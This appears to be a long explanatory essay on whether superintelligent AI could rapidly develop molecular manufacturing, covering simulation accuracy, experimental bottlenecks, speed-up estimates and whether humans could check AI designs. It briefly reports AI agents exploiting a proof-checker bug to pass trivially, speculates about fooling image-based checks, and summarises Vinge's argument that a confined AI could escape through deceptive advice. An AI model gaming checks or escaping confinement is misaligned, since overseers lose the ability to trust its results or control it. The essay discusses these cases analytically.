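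| Carbon version of the tool on bare silicon | Bond to the tool stronger, at 5.488 eV, favouring removal of silicon | Removed silicon in 163 of 163 trials |

The first row is a reason to worry about relying on simulation alone. In the 2004 calculations, the tool bonded easily to the diamond, releasing about 3 eV. Pulling it away again would take about 5 eV, and taking the carbon back off the diamond would take about 1 eV less than leaving it there. If the atoms followed the path that required less energy, the tool would almost never work.

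The later study modelled the motion in more detail and got the opposite result. The computational physicist who reviewed the field in 2023 thought it strange that the atoms would end up in the higher-energy state every time, but wasn't sure enough of the method to call the result wrong. Nobody has tested the tool on diamond, so the disagreement is unresolved. CBN Nano Technologies' success doesn't settle it, because its tool holds the carbon pair by one end and works on silicon.

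In the second row, the strengths of the bonds to the tool and to the chip differ by 0.06 eV, which is smaller than a typical DFT error and not much larger than a CCSD(T) error. Blue and colleagues calculated the same two strengths slightly differently and got a difference of 0.03 eV. The calculated strengths were therefore too close to show whether the tool would work.

Cowie and colleagues simulated the whole movement, and the carbon went to the chip, as it nearly always did in the experiment. But they published the simulation together with the experiment, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction made beforehand.

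Calculation also helped the researchers predict failures. They found only one other reaction likely at first contact, the removal of a hydrogen atom from the chip, which turned out to be one of the most common failures. They also suggested from their calculations that the carbon might pick up a nearby hydrogen after leaving the tool, but nobody observed this. One unwanted carbon structure appeared repeatedly, and the researchers proposed two explanations but could not tell which was right.

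On bare silicon, the bonds between silicon atoms were the weakest, at about 2.2 to 2.6 eV each. A surface atom has three of them, so breaking them all at once would take more energy than breaking the germanium bond. Breaking them one after another is easier, and whether that happens depends on the tool's exact path. This explains why the same tool left its carbon only about half the time, a figure that could not have been worked out from bond strengths alone.

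The last row is the best evidence for design by calculation, because swapping germanium for carbon changed the result as the researchers had expected. They also shortened the tool's legs, however, so the swap may not explain the whole change. And they predicted only that removal would become more likely, not that it would happen every time.

Comparing two similar tools is easier than predicting how well one will work, because many of the errors are the same in both calculations and cancel out. A superintelligence could therefore use calculation to improve tools that already work, but its calculations would be less reliable for choosing the first tool for a new kind of reaction.

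### What a theorist can miss

In Moriarty's failed attempt on diamond, poor images of the surface made all the theorists' work on tool design useless in practice. The physicist who reviewed the field in 2023 argued that a theorist can easily overlook such a problem, and that someone outside the field has almost no chance of predicting it.

This is a strong argument against expecting a design to work because it works in simulation. It is a weaker argument about superintelligence, because the problems were hard only for theorists to see. Moriarty, an experienced experimenter, had warned of similar difficulties in 2004, before his own attempt began. An AI that had read every paper on diamond surfaces would probably know at least as much as he did.

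Researchers often don't report failed attempts or the tricks that make a procedure work, and some published results are wrong. An AI without a laboratory could compare papers with one another and with theory, but sometimes it couldn't tell which result to believe.

Calculation cannot supply some facts, such as which stray molecule has landed on a particular chip or which way up a tool molecule has attached itself, because the laws of physics don't determine them. Someone has to check, or design a procedure that works in every case.

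The head of a molecular nanotechnology company went further in an online debate, arguing that calculations fast enough to be practical have errors larger than the energy differences that matter, while accurate ones are too slow for anything bigger than a helium atom. On this view, any designer, however intelligent, would need years of laboratory work to make up for these limits.

The first point fits the silicon results well. The second is wrong, because researchers have run CCSD(T) on thousands of arrangements of organic molecules. The entrepreneur also claimed that DFT ignores the weak attractions between surfaces, but modern versions, including the one CBN Nano Technologies used, have corrections for them.

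The entrepreneur's best argument is that an AI that invented a better force model for mechanosynthesis would have little data to check it against. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from more than a hundred thousand structures that scientists had measured, and no comparable collection exists for mechanosynthesis. But AlphaFold also undermines the view that hard physics must stay hard. People had long argued that simulating a folding protein atom by atom would take far too much computing, and the program avoided that calculation by finding patterns in the measurements. This is a good precedent for an AI finding an unexpected shortcut, though only where such data exist.

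### What a better designer could do differently

Defenders of the claim reply that little can be inferred from today's methods about the limits of a much better mind. It might invent faster algorithms, notice patterns in existing data that people have missed, or find a narrow class of structures that is unusually easy to predict. The reply is reasonable, since chemists have already found ways around the seventh power, and people's failure to solve a problem is poor evidence that nobody could. But it doesn't show that any of these discoveries exist to be made.

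Epoch AI suggests asking what a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build, which is easier than trying to imagine a superintelligence. If these AIs could develop molecular manufacturing, a billion smarter ones surely could too. But a problem too hard for expert-level AIs might still be easy for smarter ones, so this approach can't show that molecular manufacturing is beyond a superintelligence. Epoch AI says almost nobody is doing this kind of analysis.

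A good designer can also avoid questions that are hard to answer. If parts are large, rigid and slow enough, moving them will not break or form any bonds, so simple mechanical models are enough. An AI could therefore probably design most of a factory's gears and bearings by calculation, and even the sceptical entrepreneur expected AI to help greatly with this kind of engineering. The reactions that make those parts are harder to design this way, though where there are alternatives, the AI could choose reactions with large energy margins.

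The most persuasive reply is that a better mind would choose better experiments. The entrepreneur objected that millions of force models might fit the published results, with no way to tell which was right. If a million models fit, an experiment for which half of them predicted one outcome and half another would eliminate half, so 20 such experiments could identify the right one. If 99 percent of the models predicted the same outcome, an experiment would usually eliminate only 1 percent, and nearly 1,400 experiments would be needed.

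The figure of 20 is optimistic. It assumes that one of the million models is right and that every result is clear, but the germanium tool gave different outcomes from one trial to the next on bare silicon. A useful experiment might also need a tool molecule that nobody has made. Still, the example shows why a few experiments could be far more useful than none. The claim that a superintelligence would need only a few is much easier to defend than the claim that it could do without them.

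### Ten thousand engineers and a billion years

Another participant in the online debate proposed a thought experiment about the stronger claim. A team of 10,000 of the smartest human scientists and engineers never die, forget nothing and have a billion years to think. They cannot run any useful experiments, and their computers can perform only 10³⁰ arithmetic operations in total. The participant guessed that the team would have about a 40 percent chance of designing working molecular manufacturing, and supposed that a superintelligence would be more capable still.

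The limit on computing is generous by today's standards. A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second would need about 30,000 years to reach it. That is roughly enough computing to produce a million datasets like the one Levine and colleagues released. But with CCSD(T), a million times more computing allows only about seven times as many atoms. The team could do little of the arithmetic by hand. At one operation per person per second, they would complete about 3 × 10²⁰ operations in a billion years, a tiny fraction of what the computers could do. The extra time would help only if it led to better ideas, such as a method that needed far fewer operations.

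The entrepreneur replied that the team would certainly fail and compared its task to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back. No amount of thought would help, because the team has no information about the answer.

The comparison fits chemistry poorly, because known equations determine much of the answer there. It fits better for contamination, mislabelled results and the behaviour of a particular instrument, which the team could not work out from equations. The team could try to make everything tolerant of such problems, but it would have to do so without ever having seen them.

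The participant who proposed the experiment also thought that a similar team, given only the books and knowledge of 1900, could probably reinvent most modern technology on the first attempt by building everything with large safety margins. The entrepreneur called this hindsight, because everyone now knows that aeroplanes and rockets work and that people could build them with the tools they had. Nobody knows whether a nanofactory would work or whether people could build one with the tools they have, so the 40 percent is best read as one person's guess about whether a path exists and whether it could be found by thought alone.

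## How much AI would shorten the development time

Drexler expected AI to speed up engineering long before any program could do an engineer's job. In *Engines of Creation*, he compared nerve signals with signals in electronic circuits and estimated that an AI engineer on suitable hardware could think about a million times faster than a person. It could do a year of a human engineer's design work in ten seconds, and centuries of it in an hour.

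In the nanotechnology supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a superintelligence running on existing computer hardware could probably think at least 10,000 times faster than people. At that speed, 40 years of human thought would take about a day and a half. They regard molecular manufacturing as mostly a problem of thinking, and they guess that testing need not take very long.

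Both figures describe the speed of thought. Someone still has to make the tool molecules, cool the microscope, try the reaction and check the result, and a designer who thinks 10,000 times faster doesn't speed up those steps by the same factor.

### From faster thought to faster development

Suppose a development programme would take people T years. A fraction f of that time goes on physical work, such as building equipment and waiting for experiments, and the rest goes on thinking. If AI makes the thinking s times faster and the physical work q times faster, the programme takes

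T′ = T × [(1 − f)/s + f/q]

In a 50-year programme with f = 0.2 and s = 10,000, the 40 years of thinking shrink to a day and a half. The whole programme then takes about ten years if the physical work goes no faster (q = 1), or about one year if it goes ten times faster (q = 10).

Making the AI think faster soon saves little extra time. With q = 1, an AI that thought 100 times faster than people would finish in 10.4 years. Drexler's millionfold speed-up would save only about a day and a half compared with the 10,000-fold one. The other two quantities matter much more, as the table shows for the same 50-year programme with s = 10,000.

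| Share of time spent on physical work | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 years | 3 months | 11 days |
| 20% | 10 years | 1 year | 5 weeks |
| 50% | 25 years | 2.5 years | 3 months |
| 80% | 40 years | 4 years | 5 months |

Nobody has measured f for mechanosynthesis, and the 50 years are only an illustration. The formula also treats thinking and physical work as sequential, but in a laboratory they overlap, so f should be the share of the time that would remain if all the thinking were instant. For surface chemistry, that share is probably well above 20 percent. Moriarty's group spent much of its ten months on diamond struggling with samples and damaged tips, and better ideas would have removed only some of that work.

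The formula could also understate the speedup, because it keeps the number of experiments fixed and a superintelligence might need fewer. If it needed only a fifth as many, the ten years of physical work would fall to two, or to about ten weeks with q = 10.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept the basic logic. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another online supplement to their book, they describe a shopping trip that takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip only to 72 minutes, because the shopper still spends an hour choosing groceries. They agree that very fast thinkers would often have to wait for results, but expect them to find ways to wait less.

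### What sets the speed of physical work

The easiest way to save time is to keep the equipment running. A week has 168 hours, so if people use an instrument for 40 of them, a robot that ran it day and night would make q about 4 without adding instruments. Extra instruments would also speed up experiments that don't depend on each other. Ten microscopes could repeat one carbon placement 200 times, about as many as Cowie and colleagues did, in a tenth of the time one would take.

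Extra laboratories help less when each experiment depends on the one before. If researchers need only the earlier result to start the next experiment, other laboratories can prepare for each possible result in advance. Ten yes-or-no results in a row have 1,024 possible combinations, so about a thousand laboratories could explore them all at once. Twenty results would take about a million laboratories.

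At other times, an experiment needs the physical product of the previous one, so adding laboratories can't remove the wait. Bootstrapping works this way because each generation of tools has to make the next. At one week per device, Phoenix's sequence of about 60 devices would take over a year, however many people and robots worked on it.

The average speedup also depends mostly on the steps that speed up least. If robots did half of the physical work 50 times faster, but the other half, such as synthesising new tool molecules, went only twice as fast, the overall q would be just under 4.

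Yudkowsky and Soares list several ways to speed up experiments. Researchers could replace a slow test with a fast one, run many quick but unreliable tests in parallel, or combine several tests into one and work out what each one showed by thinking harder. Engineers already pack as many instruments as they can into a space probe because sending another is so expensive. Mechanosynthesis researchers could do the same, for example by putting several kinds of tool molecule on one chip so that they could compare them without warming up the microscope and starting again.

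Some of their other suggestions are more speculative. An AI might order a single bacterium with the genes to make a whole set of drugs, instead of placing many separate orders with a laboratory. It might also design a bacterium that responds to radio signals, so that the AI could send it instructions without waiting for human technicians. People would have to develop and test these organisms first, and they would be much more useful on the biological route to a nanofactory than on the route that works in a vacuum.

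They also suggest skipping some tests and building a device that works whatever the results would have been. Engineers gave GPS satellites two clock settings, one with a correction for Einstein's theory of relativity and one without. This approach is sensible when there are only two possibilities and a second setting is easy to add. A machine with ten independent uncertainties, each with two possible answers, would have to work under 1,024 combinations. That would be hard to achieve in a first device that someone has to assemble a few atoms at a time.

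Their best historical example is the Human Genome Project. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. This is good evidence that q can rise sharply during a project. But the researchers needed about eleven years to reach that stage, and the whole project took only 13 percent less time than planned. An AI would likewise have to build its faster instruments before it could benefit from them.

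### A century of progress in under a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give the most detailed general estimate of how much AI could speed up technological progress. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they argue that AI will probably produce a century's worth of progress in less than ten years. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers it would take to do the same thinking.

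They estimate that the cost of running an AI of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run AI grows about 2.5-fold. The effective number of AI researchers could therefore grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4 percent. They think AI research effort will probably match human effort within two decades, after which the combined effort would grow enormously.

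Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because discoveries get harder as a field matures and people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. After allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over a decade to produce a century of progress.

In their conservative scenario, the largest training runs have stopped growing by the time AI matches human researchers, and AI does not improve itself at a self-sustaining, accelerating rate. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade, which they say would be enough for more than 300 years of progress. That increase in effort is about 17,000 times larger than the 600-fold increase, but it produces only about three times as much progress.

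These calculations cover only thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse require ten times as much research effort to allow for experiments and equipment, and the conservative scenario still comfortably exceeds that requirement. But the factor of ten is an assumption, and it implies that more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. That is partly true, since AI researchers could reuse old data, run simulations and plan each experiment very carefully, but thinking can't replace a necessary physical step, such as making a part that the next machine needs.

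MacAskill and Moorhouse also reply that overall progress is an average across fields. They write that there could be a century of progress in a decade even if medicine and high-energy physics stood still, provided that fields such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology moved fast enough. This is a fair defence of the estimate, but it makes the estimate less useful for predicting any single technology, including molecular manufacturing, which could fail to appear in that decade even if the estimate is right.

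If the tenfold speed-up applied to a 50-year nanofactory programme, the programme would take five years. To achieve this, the physical work would have to go twice as fast with f = 0.2, five times as fast with f = 0.5, and eight times as fast with f = 0.8. None of these speed-ups is outlandish, though an eightfold one would be hard to reach if many of the steps had to be done in sequence.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect an "industrial explosion". Machines have always needed people to run and repair them, so a shortage of workers eventually limits output however many machines there are. If AI and dextrous robots could replace nearly all skilled labour, factories could make the parts for more robots, factories and power plants, and industry could double again and again.

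They think the main obstacles are controlling the robots and making them cheaply. They say general-purpose robots in 2025 were about as dexterous as an extremely drunk person, although a surgical robot under human control can peel a quail egg without damaging the membrane inside. They expect costs to fall as production grows, as happened with solar panels, whose price per watt has dropped more than 200-fold since 1976. Epoch AI cites a related analysis by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in weeks.

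An industrial explosion of this kind would not need nanofactories. It could help to develop them by supplying far more laboratories and instruments, but only after the robots had become good enough and industry had started to grow. Alternatively, a nanofactory might come first and cause the explosion, since nanofactories have calculated doubling times of hours. Drexler seems to have had something like this in mind when he wrote, in a passage Hanson quotes on Overcoming Bias, that the change "could unfold at the speed of new digital media". That may be reasonable once working factories can download designs, but it doesn't apply to building the first one.

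Ajeya Cotra, whom Epoch AI quotes, thinks a large population of superhuman AIs would probably develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. For a 50-year programme to take two years, the physical work would have to go five times faster if it made up 20% of the original time (f = 0.2), and twenty times faster if it made up 80% (f = 0.8). Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AIs would improve very quickly once they automated AI research, but is less sure that a shortage of brilliant workers is the main thing holding back technologies like molecular nanotechnology.

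### What Google DeepMind's researchers wrote about nanobots

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind are more cautious. In *From AGI to ASI*, which discusses how AI might progress from roughly human level to superintelligence, they write that even AI far beyond human level would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it could "reshape matter arbitrarily with nanobots". The same sentence mentions curing ageing, uploading human brains and building Dyson spheres, structures that would surround a star to collect its energy.

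The sentence is about certainty, and in it the researchers neither predict nanobots nor rule them out. James Pethokoukis, who quoted the passage in his newsletter Faster, Please!, said it made him suspect that they think a superintelligence might well be able to do such things. They may think so, but the sentence gives little support for that reading. Molecular manufacturing also requires much less than rearranging matter "arbitrarily", since Drexler himself says that no device could make every possible object.

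Genewein and colleagues reserve the term "superintelligence" for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time or less. This definition is not evidence that a superintelligence could finish a ten-year nanofactory project in one year. If the experiments could not go ten times faster, no AI would meet the definition on that problem.

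Genewein and colleagues also discuss physical limits. Any process that a computer can't simulate precisely enough has to run in real time. Some arrangements of matter are impossible to make with finite space and energy, and the possible ones still take time and energy to build. They add that these limits don't make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence would have a specific ability.

Genewein and colleagues also argue that AI could enlarge the research workforce faster than training people could. Keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, and training that many people takes years. A company could run 20 times as many digital researchers within hours by moving computing power from other work, or within weeks by installing new hardware. But they apply this argument only to the thinking part of research.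 Digital researchers would still have to wait for experiments, which might have to become larger as the research advanced.

One of their suggested obstacles, the "Embodied Bottleneck", would slow AI down further. It depends on a hypothesis that AI trained mainly on human writing may be unable to form fundamentally new concepts. Such an AI would have to learn new concepts from raw observations and check them against the physical world, so reaction rates and the speed at which matter can be handled would limit its progress. The hypothesis may matter less for molecular manufacturing than for basic physics, because quantum mechanics already describes the bonds and the first nanofactory might not need any new concepts. AI would still have to wait for experiments, whether or not it needed new concepts.

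### Experiments, capital and institutions

A comment on the newsletter Understanding AI makes the sceptical case using the example of a rocket. A million AIs thinking 100 times faster than people could design one much sooner than a human team, but somebody would still have to build and test it, and AI could speed that up only to a limited extent. Rocket engineers needed such tests even though they had Tsiolkovsky's equation. But a rocket is very large, while a molecular device would use almost no material and, at the predicted speeds, run through many cycles a second. The slow parts would be making the device and observing what it had done.

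Laboratories also need money and equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that extra thinking becomes less useful if the supply of equipment doesn't grow with it. They expect people to invest heavily in experiments, with AI scientists directing human technicians until robots can take over. Money seems a fairly weak constraint on the early stages of molecular manufacturing. Jones estimates that $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field, which is a small sum for a government or a large company. Custom-built microscopes and people who know how to use them would probably be harder to obtain quickly.

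Institutional rules can also slow development. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the US Food and Drug Administration, which must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days in advance. Its meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine took place almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. Such rules could delay medical nanodevices for years, since drug trials have to wait for human bodies to respond. They would slow a prototype factory in a private laboratory much less.

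Governments could also slow AI research. Genewein and colleagues consider this plausible after a serious accident or a public backlash, though they think competition between countries might override it. Such a slowdown would delay superintelligence more than it would delay the chemistry, and laboratories could keep improving molecular tools in the meantime.

### What AI has sped up so far

The most impressive results are in software and mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list achievements such as translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The AI that found the flaws also drafted patches for them. Another AI run produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT,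 reported the Linux and mathematics results itself.

These figures measure output on particular tasks, which can rise much faster than the pace of a whole research programme. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has found no sustained doubling in the pace of its own AI progress. The formula suggests why overall progress can lag. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times faster, because the other half takes as long as before.

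AI research should also be one of the easiest kinds of research for AI to automate. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), that AI could automate it without robots because the researchers do all their work on computers. He contrasted it with biology, which might need a lot of laboratory work. This is a good reason to expect AI itself to improve quickly, but also a reason not to assume that chemistry would keep up. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* likewise disputes the common inference that an AI able to do AI research would soon be superhuman at everything else.

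Automated chemistry laboratories provide more direct evidence about q. In 2020, a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool ran 688 experiments in eight days to search for a better catalyst, and found a mixture about six times as active as the ones it started with. It chose each new batch based on earlier results, without human help. A tenfold speed-up over a human chemist is quite believable for routine experiments like these.

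In 2023, researchers reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, had made 41 of 58 target inorganic compounds in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and argued that it had discovered no new materials. They said the software had often mistaken known compounds with disordered structures for new ones with ordered structures. The robots had mixed and heated powders quickly enough, but identifying the products was harder.

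This difficulty is more severe in mechanosynthesis. Both laboratories worked with visible amounts of material, which they could measure with standard instruments, whereas a microscope operator has only an image of a few atoms.

Trial and error is much easier in software. A programmer can run a test in seconds, check the result automatically, and restore the old version if the new one fails. Each attempt to place carbon uses up a tool molecule and may damage the site. Cowie and colleagues measured their yields from 351 attempts, whereas an AI learning to write code can try thousands of programs in a day.

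Automatic checks also become less reliable when an AI tries very hard to pass them. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. A program that compares microscope images would probably be easier to fool than a proof checker. An AI that learned from its scores might find ways to produce the right image without building the right structure.

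Computing power has increased much faster than laboratory skill before. In a letter for *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the anniversary edition of his 1986 book, Drexler (2006) wrote that computers had become 10,000 times more powerful in twenty years and that people could by then design and make a new protein in weeks. Two years later, Moriarty's group began its unsuccessful work on diamond. More computing power had made molecules easier to design, but it had not made diamond easier to clean or a damaged tip easier to repair.

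AI could still speed up some of the laboratory work. A program could run a microscope day and night, recognise a damaged tool molecule and choose the next site. People now do these tasks by hand or with simple software. Developing new tool molecules would take longer, because someone has to synthesise each one and find out how it lands on the surface. If physical work made up half of a 50-year programme and went four times faster, and AI reduced the time for the other half to almost nothing, the first nanofactory would take a little over six years.

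## What it would mean to outpace human understanding and planning

If a first nanofactory took six years to develop instead of fifty, governments would have much less time to prepare, but engineers might still fully understand it. People who say a superintelligence would take molecular manufacturing beyond humanity often combine three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

In the mildest sense, the technology would arrive faster than institutions could respond, which could happen even if everyone understood it. The mathematician John von Neumann had this worry about technology in general in a 1955 essay, which Nielsen (2024) quotes at length in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* Von Neumann saw no cure for the dangers of progress except a long series of small, correct decisions, and he asked whether people could adjust quickly enough. Testing the claim would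 require comparing the time from the first clear warning to widespread use with the time from that warning to working rules.

A stronger claim is that nobody would understand the device, even though it used only known principles. Biology already provides examples. In 2016, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with only 473 genes, close to the fewest it could live on, and did not know what 149 of them did. They had synthesised all of its DNA, and nobody doubts that it runs on ordinary chemistry. To show that a nanofactory was just as hard to understand, someone would need to have a working one and find that a team of specialists couldn't explain it, even with the full design and plenty of time. One engineer's failure to explain it would prove little, since no single person understands every part of an airliner.

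The strongest claim is that the device would depend on principles people have not discovered. Good evidence would be a machine that repeatedly does something current theory rules out or can't explain, confirmed by independent laboratories. Nielsen's historical example is the atomic bomb. Two inert pieces of metal, each light enough for a person to carry, can destroy a city when brought together in the right way. This seems impossible to anyone who doesn't know about nuclear chain reactions. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said as an expert in explosives that the bomb would never go off.

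Molecular manufacturing as Drexler describes it supports only the two weaker claims. A factory that doubled in hours could easily overwhelm a regulator, and an AI could design a kilogram of product with more detail than anyone could follow. But Drexler deliberately used only known physics, so any reason to expect machines based on unknown principles has to come from an argument about superintelligence rather than from his designs.

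### The case for unknown principles

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the best-known argument of this kind in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence a point where "our models must be discarded". He wrote that animals usually adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out possibilities in their heads. Minds that could run these simulations much faster would, he argued, be as different from people as people are from animals. He added that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate carefully had already come up against "an opaque wall across the future".

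Vinge called a mind that is merely faster than a human one "weakly superhuman" and used "strong superhumanity" for one that is better in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would produce any human insight. Human engineers could eventually understand the machines that a merely faster AI designed, so it would outpace institutions more than human understanding. Only strong superhumanity would give much reason to expect machines that people could never understand.

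His argument shows that people would be bad at forecasting what a superintelligence does, but they might still be able to understand it afterwards. A weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves but knows the rules they follow and can recognise checkmate, whereas a dog can't learn the rules at all. Comparing people with animals can't settle which of the two people would resemble, but they may be more like the weak player, because writing, mathematics and instruments let them work through ideas too long to hold in one mind.

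Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that if someone showed people of the thirteenth century the correct design of an air conditioner, they still would not understand why the air came out cold. The machine compresses a vapour, which heats up, sheds its heat outdoors and turns liquid. The liquid then passes through a narrow valve into lower pressure, where it evaporates and draws heat from the room. A medieval smith could see every pipe and valve but wouldn't know how pressure affects boiling, or how much heat evaporation absorbs.

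This is the best argument for the strongest claim, because it shows that someone can have a machine's complete design and still not understand it. It is also hard to test in advance. Nielsen points out that any danger people can already describe in detail doesn't take a superhuman mind to discover. The same is true of devices, so the lack of examples is no evidence against the claim, but it does mean that the case for the claim rests almost entirely on historical comparisons.

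### What known physics still settles

The comparison with the thirteenth century leaves out how much physicists have learned since then. Medieval scholars had no correct theory of heat or matter, whereas physicists have now tested the equations for electrons extremely well, in one case to about one part in a trillion. They would very probably have detected any unknown force strong enough to affect chemical bonds.

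Known laws can still have undiscovered consequences. Physicists found in 1986 that certain copper oxides conduct electricity without resistance at unexpectedly high temperatures, and they still have no agreed explanation. Few of them think the answer will require a new fundamental law. A superintelligence could discover such an effect before people did and build a device around it, and the design would puzzle them much as an air conditioner would puzzle a medieval smith. This version of the claim about unknown principles is much more plausible than one that requires new forces.

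Exploratory engineering can also establish some of what a superintelligence could build. In the nanotechnology supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a scientist in 1850 could not have guessed most of the next century's inventions but would not have been totally helpless. They give the example of Feynman's 1959 lecture, in which he allowed 100 atoms for each bit of information and calculated that all the books ever written would fit in a cube 1/200 of an inch wide. He knew this was a safe estimate because DNA uses only about 50 atoms per bit. Today's memory cards still store information roughly 6,000 times less densely.

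Freitas used the same approach in 1998 to design an artificial red blood cell, a hard sphere a thousandth of a millimetre across that would hold oxygen under pressure. He calculated that a diamond or sapphire shell could withstand 100,000 atmospheres and that, filled to only 1,000, the sphere would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells. A person with enough of them could hold their breath for about four hours. The exact design may well fail, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, but anyone who knows the relevant physics can follow the reasoning.

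These calculations set a lower limit on what is possible, and a better designer might do far more. Four years after *Nanosystems*, Drexler and Merkle analysed another kind of computer and estimated that it would give off 10,000 times less heat per operation than the one in the book. Estimates of upper limits can also be wrong if they depend on a particular design. Freitas calculated a maximum rate at which self-copying machines could spread through the air. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, he was wrong because he assumed that radiation shielding would make up most of each machine's mass.

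Limits that come from conservation of energy are much safer to rely on. Burning a kilogram of diamond releases about 33 megajoules, so any machine that makes a kilogram from carbon dioxide must use at least that much energy. Sunlight delivers an average of about 200 watts to a square metre of ground, or 17 megajoules a day. A solar-powered factory of any design could therefore make no more than about half a kilogram of diamond a day for each square metre it covered. A planner could use this limit without understanding the factory, unless the factory had another source of power.

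### Designs that people ask to be checkable

Drexler expects advanced AI to be much easier to understand than Vinge did. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, he argued that AI would probably develop as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. Some would propose designs, others would look for faults, and people would choose among the results. Together the services could do everything expected of a superintelligence, including improving AI, without any single system pursuing plans of its own. In later essays, he applies this picture to large engineering projects, where he expects designs to be modular and checkable because the people commissioning them would ask for that.

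An experiment from the 1990s supports the idea that designs are opaque partly because nobody required them to be understandable. Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used simulated evolution to configure part of a reprogrammable chip to tell a high tone from a low one. The resulting circuit worked, but he couldn't fully explain how. It relied on a few cells with no wired connection to the output. The selection process rewarded only telling the tones apart, so it didn't favour circuits that people could understand.

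Modular designs are much easier to check. Suppose a machine has 20 parts in a row, each with 10 possible states. Testing every combination would take 10²⁰ tests. If each part affects only its neighbours, and only through a known connection, an engineer can test the 20 parts separately in 200 tests and the 19 connections in 1,900. These tests are not enough if parts also affect each other in hidden ways, as Thompson's unconnected cells did. Nanofactories that assemble products from standard blocks would suit this kind of checking fairly well.

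In 1993, Vinge had objected to an earlier version of Drexler's view, which held that people could confine a superhuman AI and safely examine its results. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who thought a million times more slowly than the prisoners did. Over years of their own time, the prisoners could surely think of "helpful advice" that would also set them free. He also thought strict rules would not solve the problem, because they would make the AI less capable, so competitors would choose a more dangerous one.

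Drexler's 2019 proposal partly answers the point about confinement, since it uses separate systems that check each other's work instead of a single confined system with years to plan. The point about competition is harder to answer. If a readable design performed much worse than an opaque one, some buyers would choose the opaque one. Nobody knows how large the difference in performance would be for molecular machines.

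### Checking a proof without understanding it

People can sometimes verify what they could not have produced. Anyone can check that a key opens a lock, and multiplying two large prime numbers is much easier than finding them from their product. The largest recent test of this in research came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts produced mainly by an unreleased AI model. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and that each selected result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

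About 42 percent of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a language that allows a computer to check every step. Mathematicians had to check the rest by reading the arguments. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after their release. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. All three were among the manuscripts without Lean proofs, as the blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI*. The company also revised 14 others. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, Infobae reported in *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

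A person checking a Lean proof needs to confirm only that the formal statement means what it should, because the computer checks the argument. The check can also be quick. OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about fluid flow, and another 17 hours to formalise and verify the solution, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. The company released the solution on 8 September, but mathematicians were still trying to understand it when they met in London on 29 October, as Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

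A Lean check also doesn't show that the accompanying paper is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrated this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but their written proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0. They asked ChatGPT to turn this argument into Lean, but it instead wrote a proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), which Lean accepted. Anyone who saw only that the Lean proof passed could easily have believed the written one was sound.

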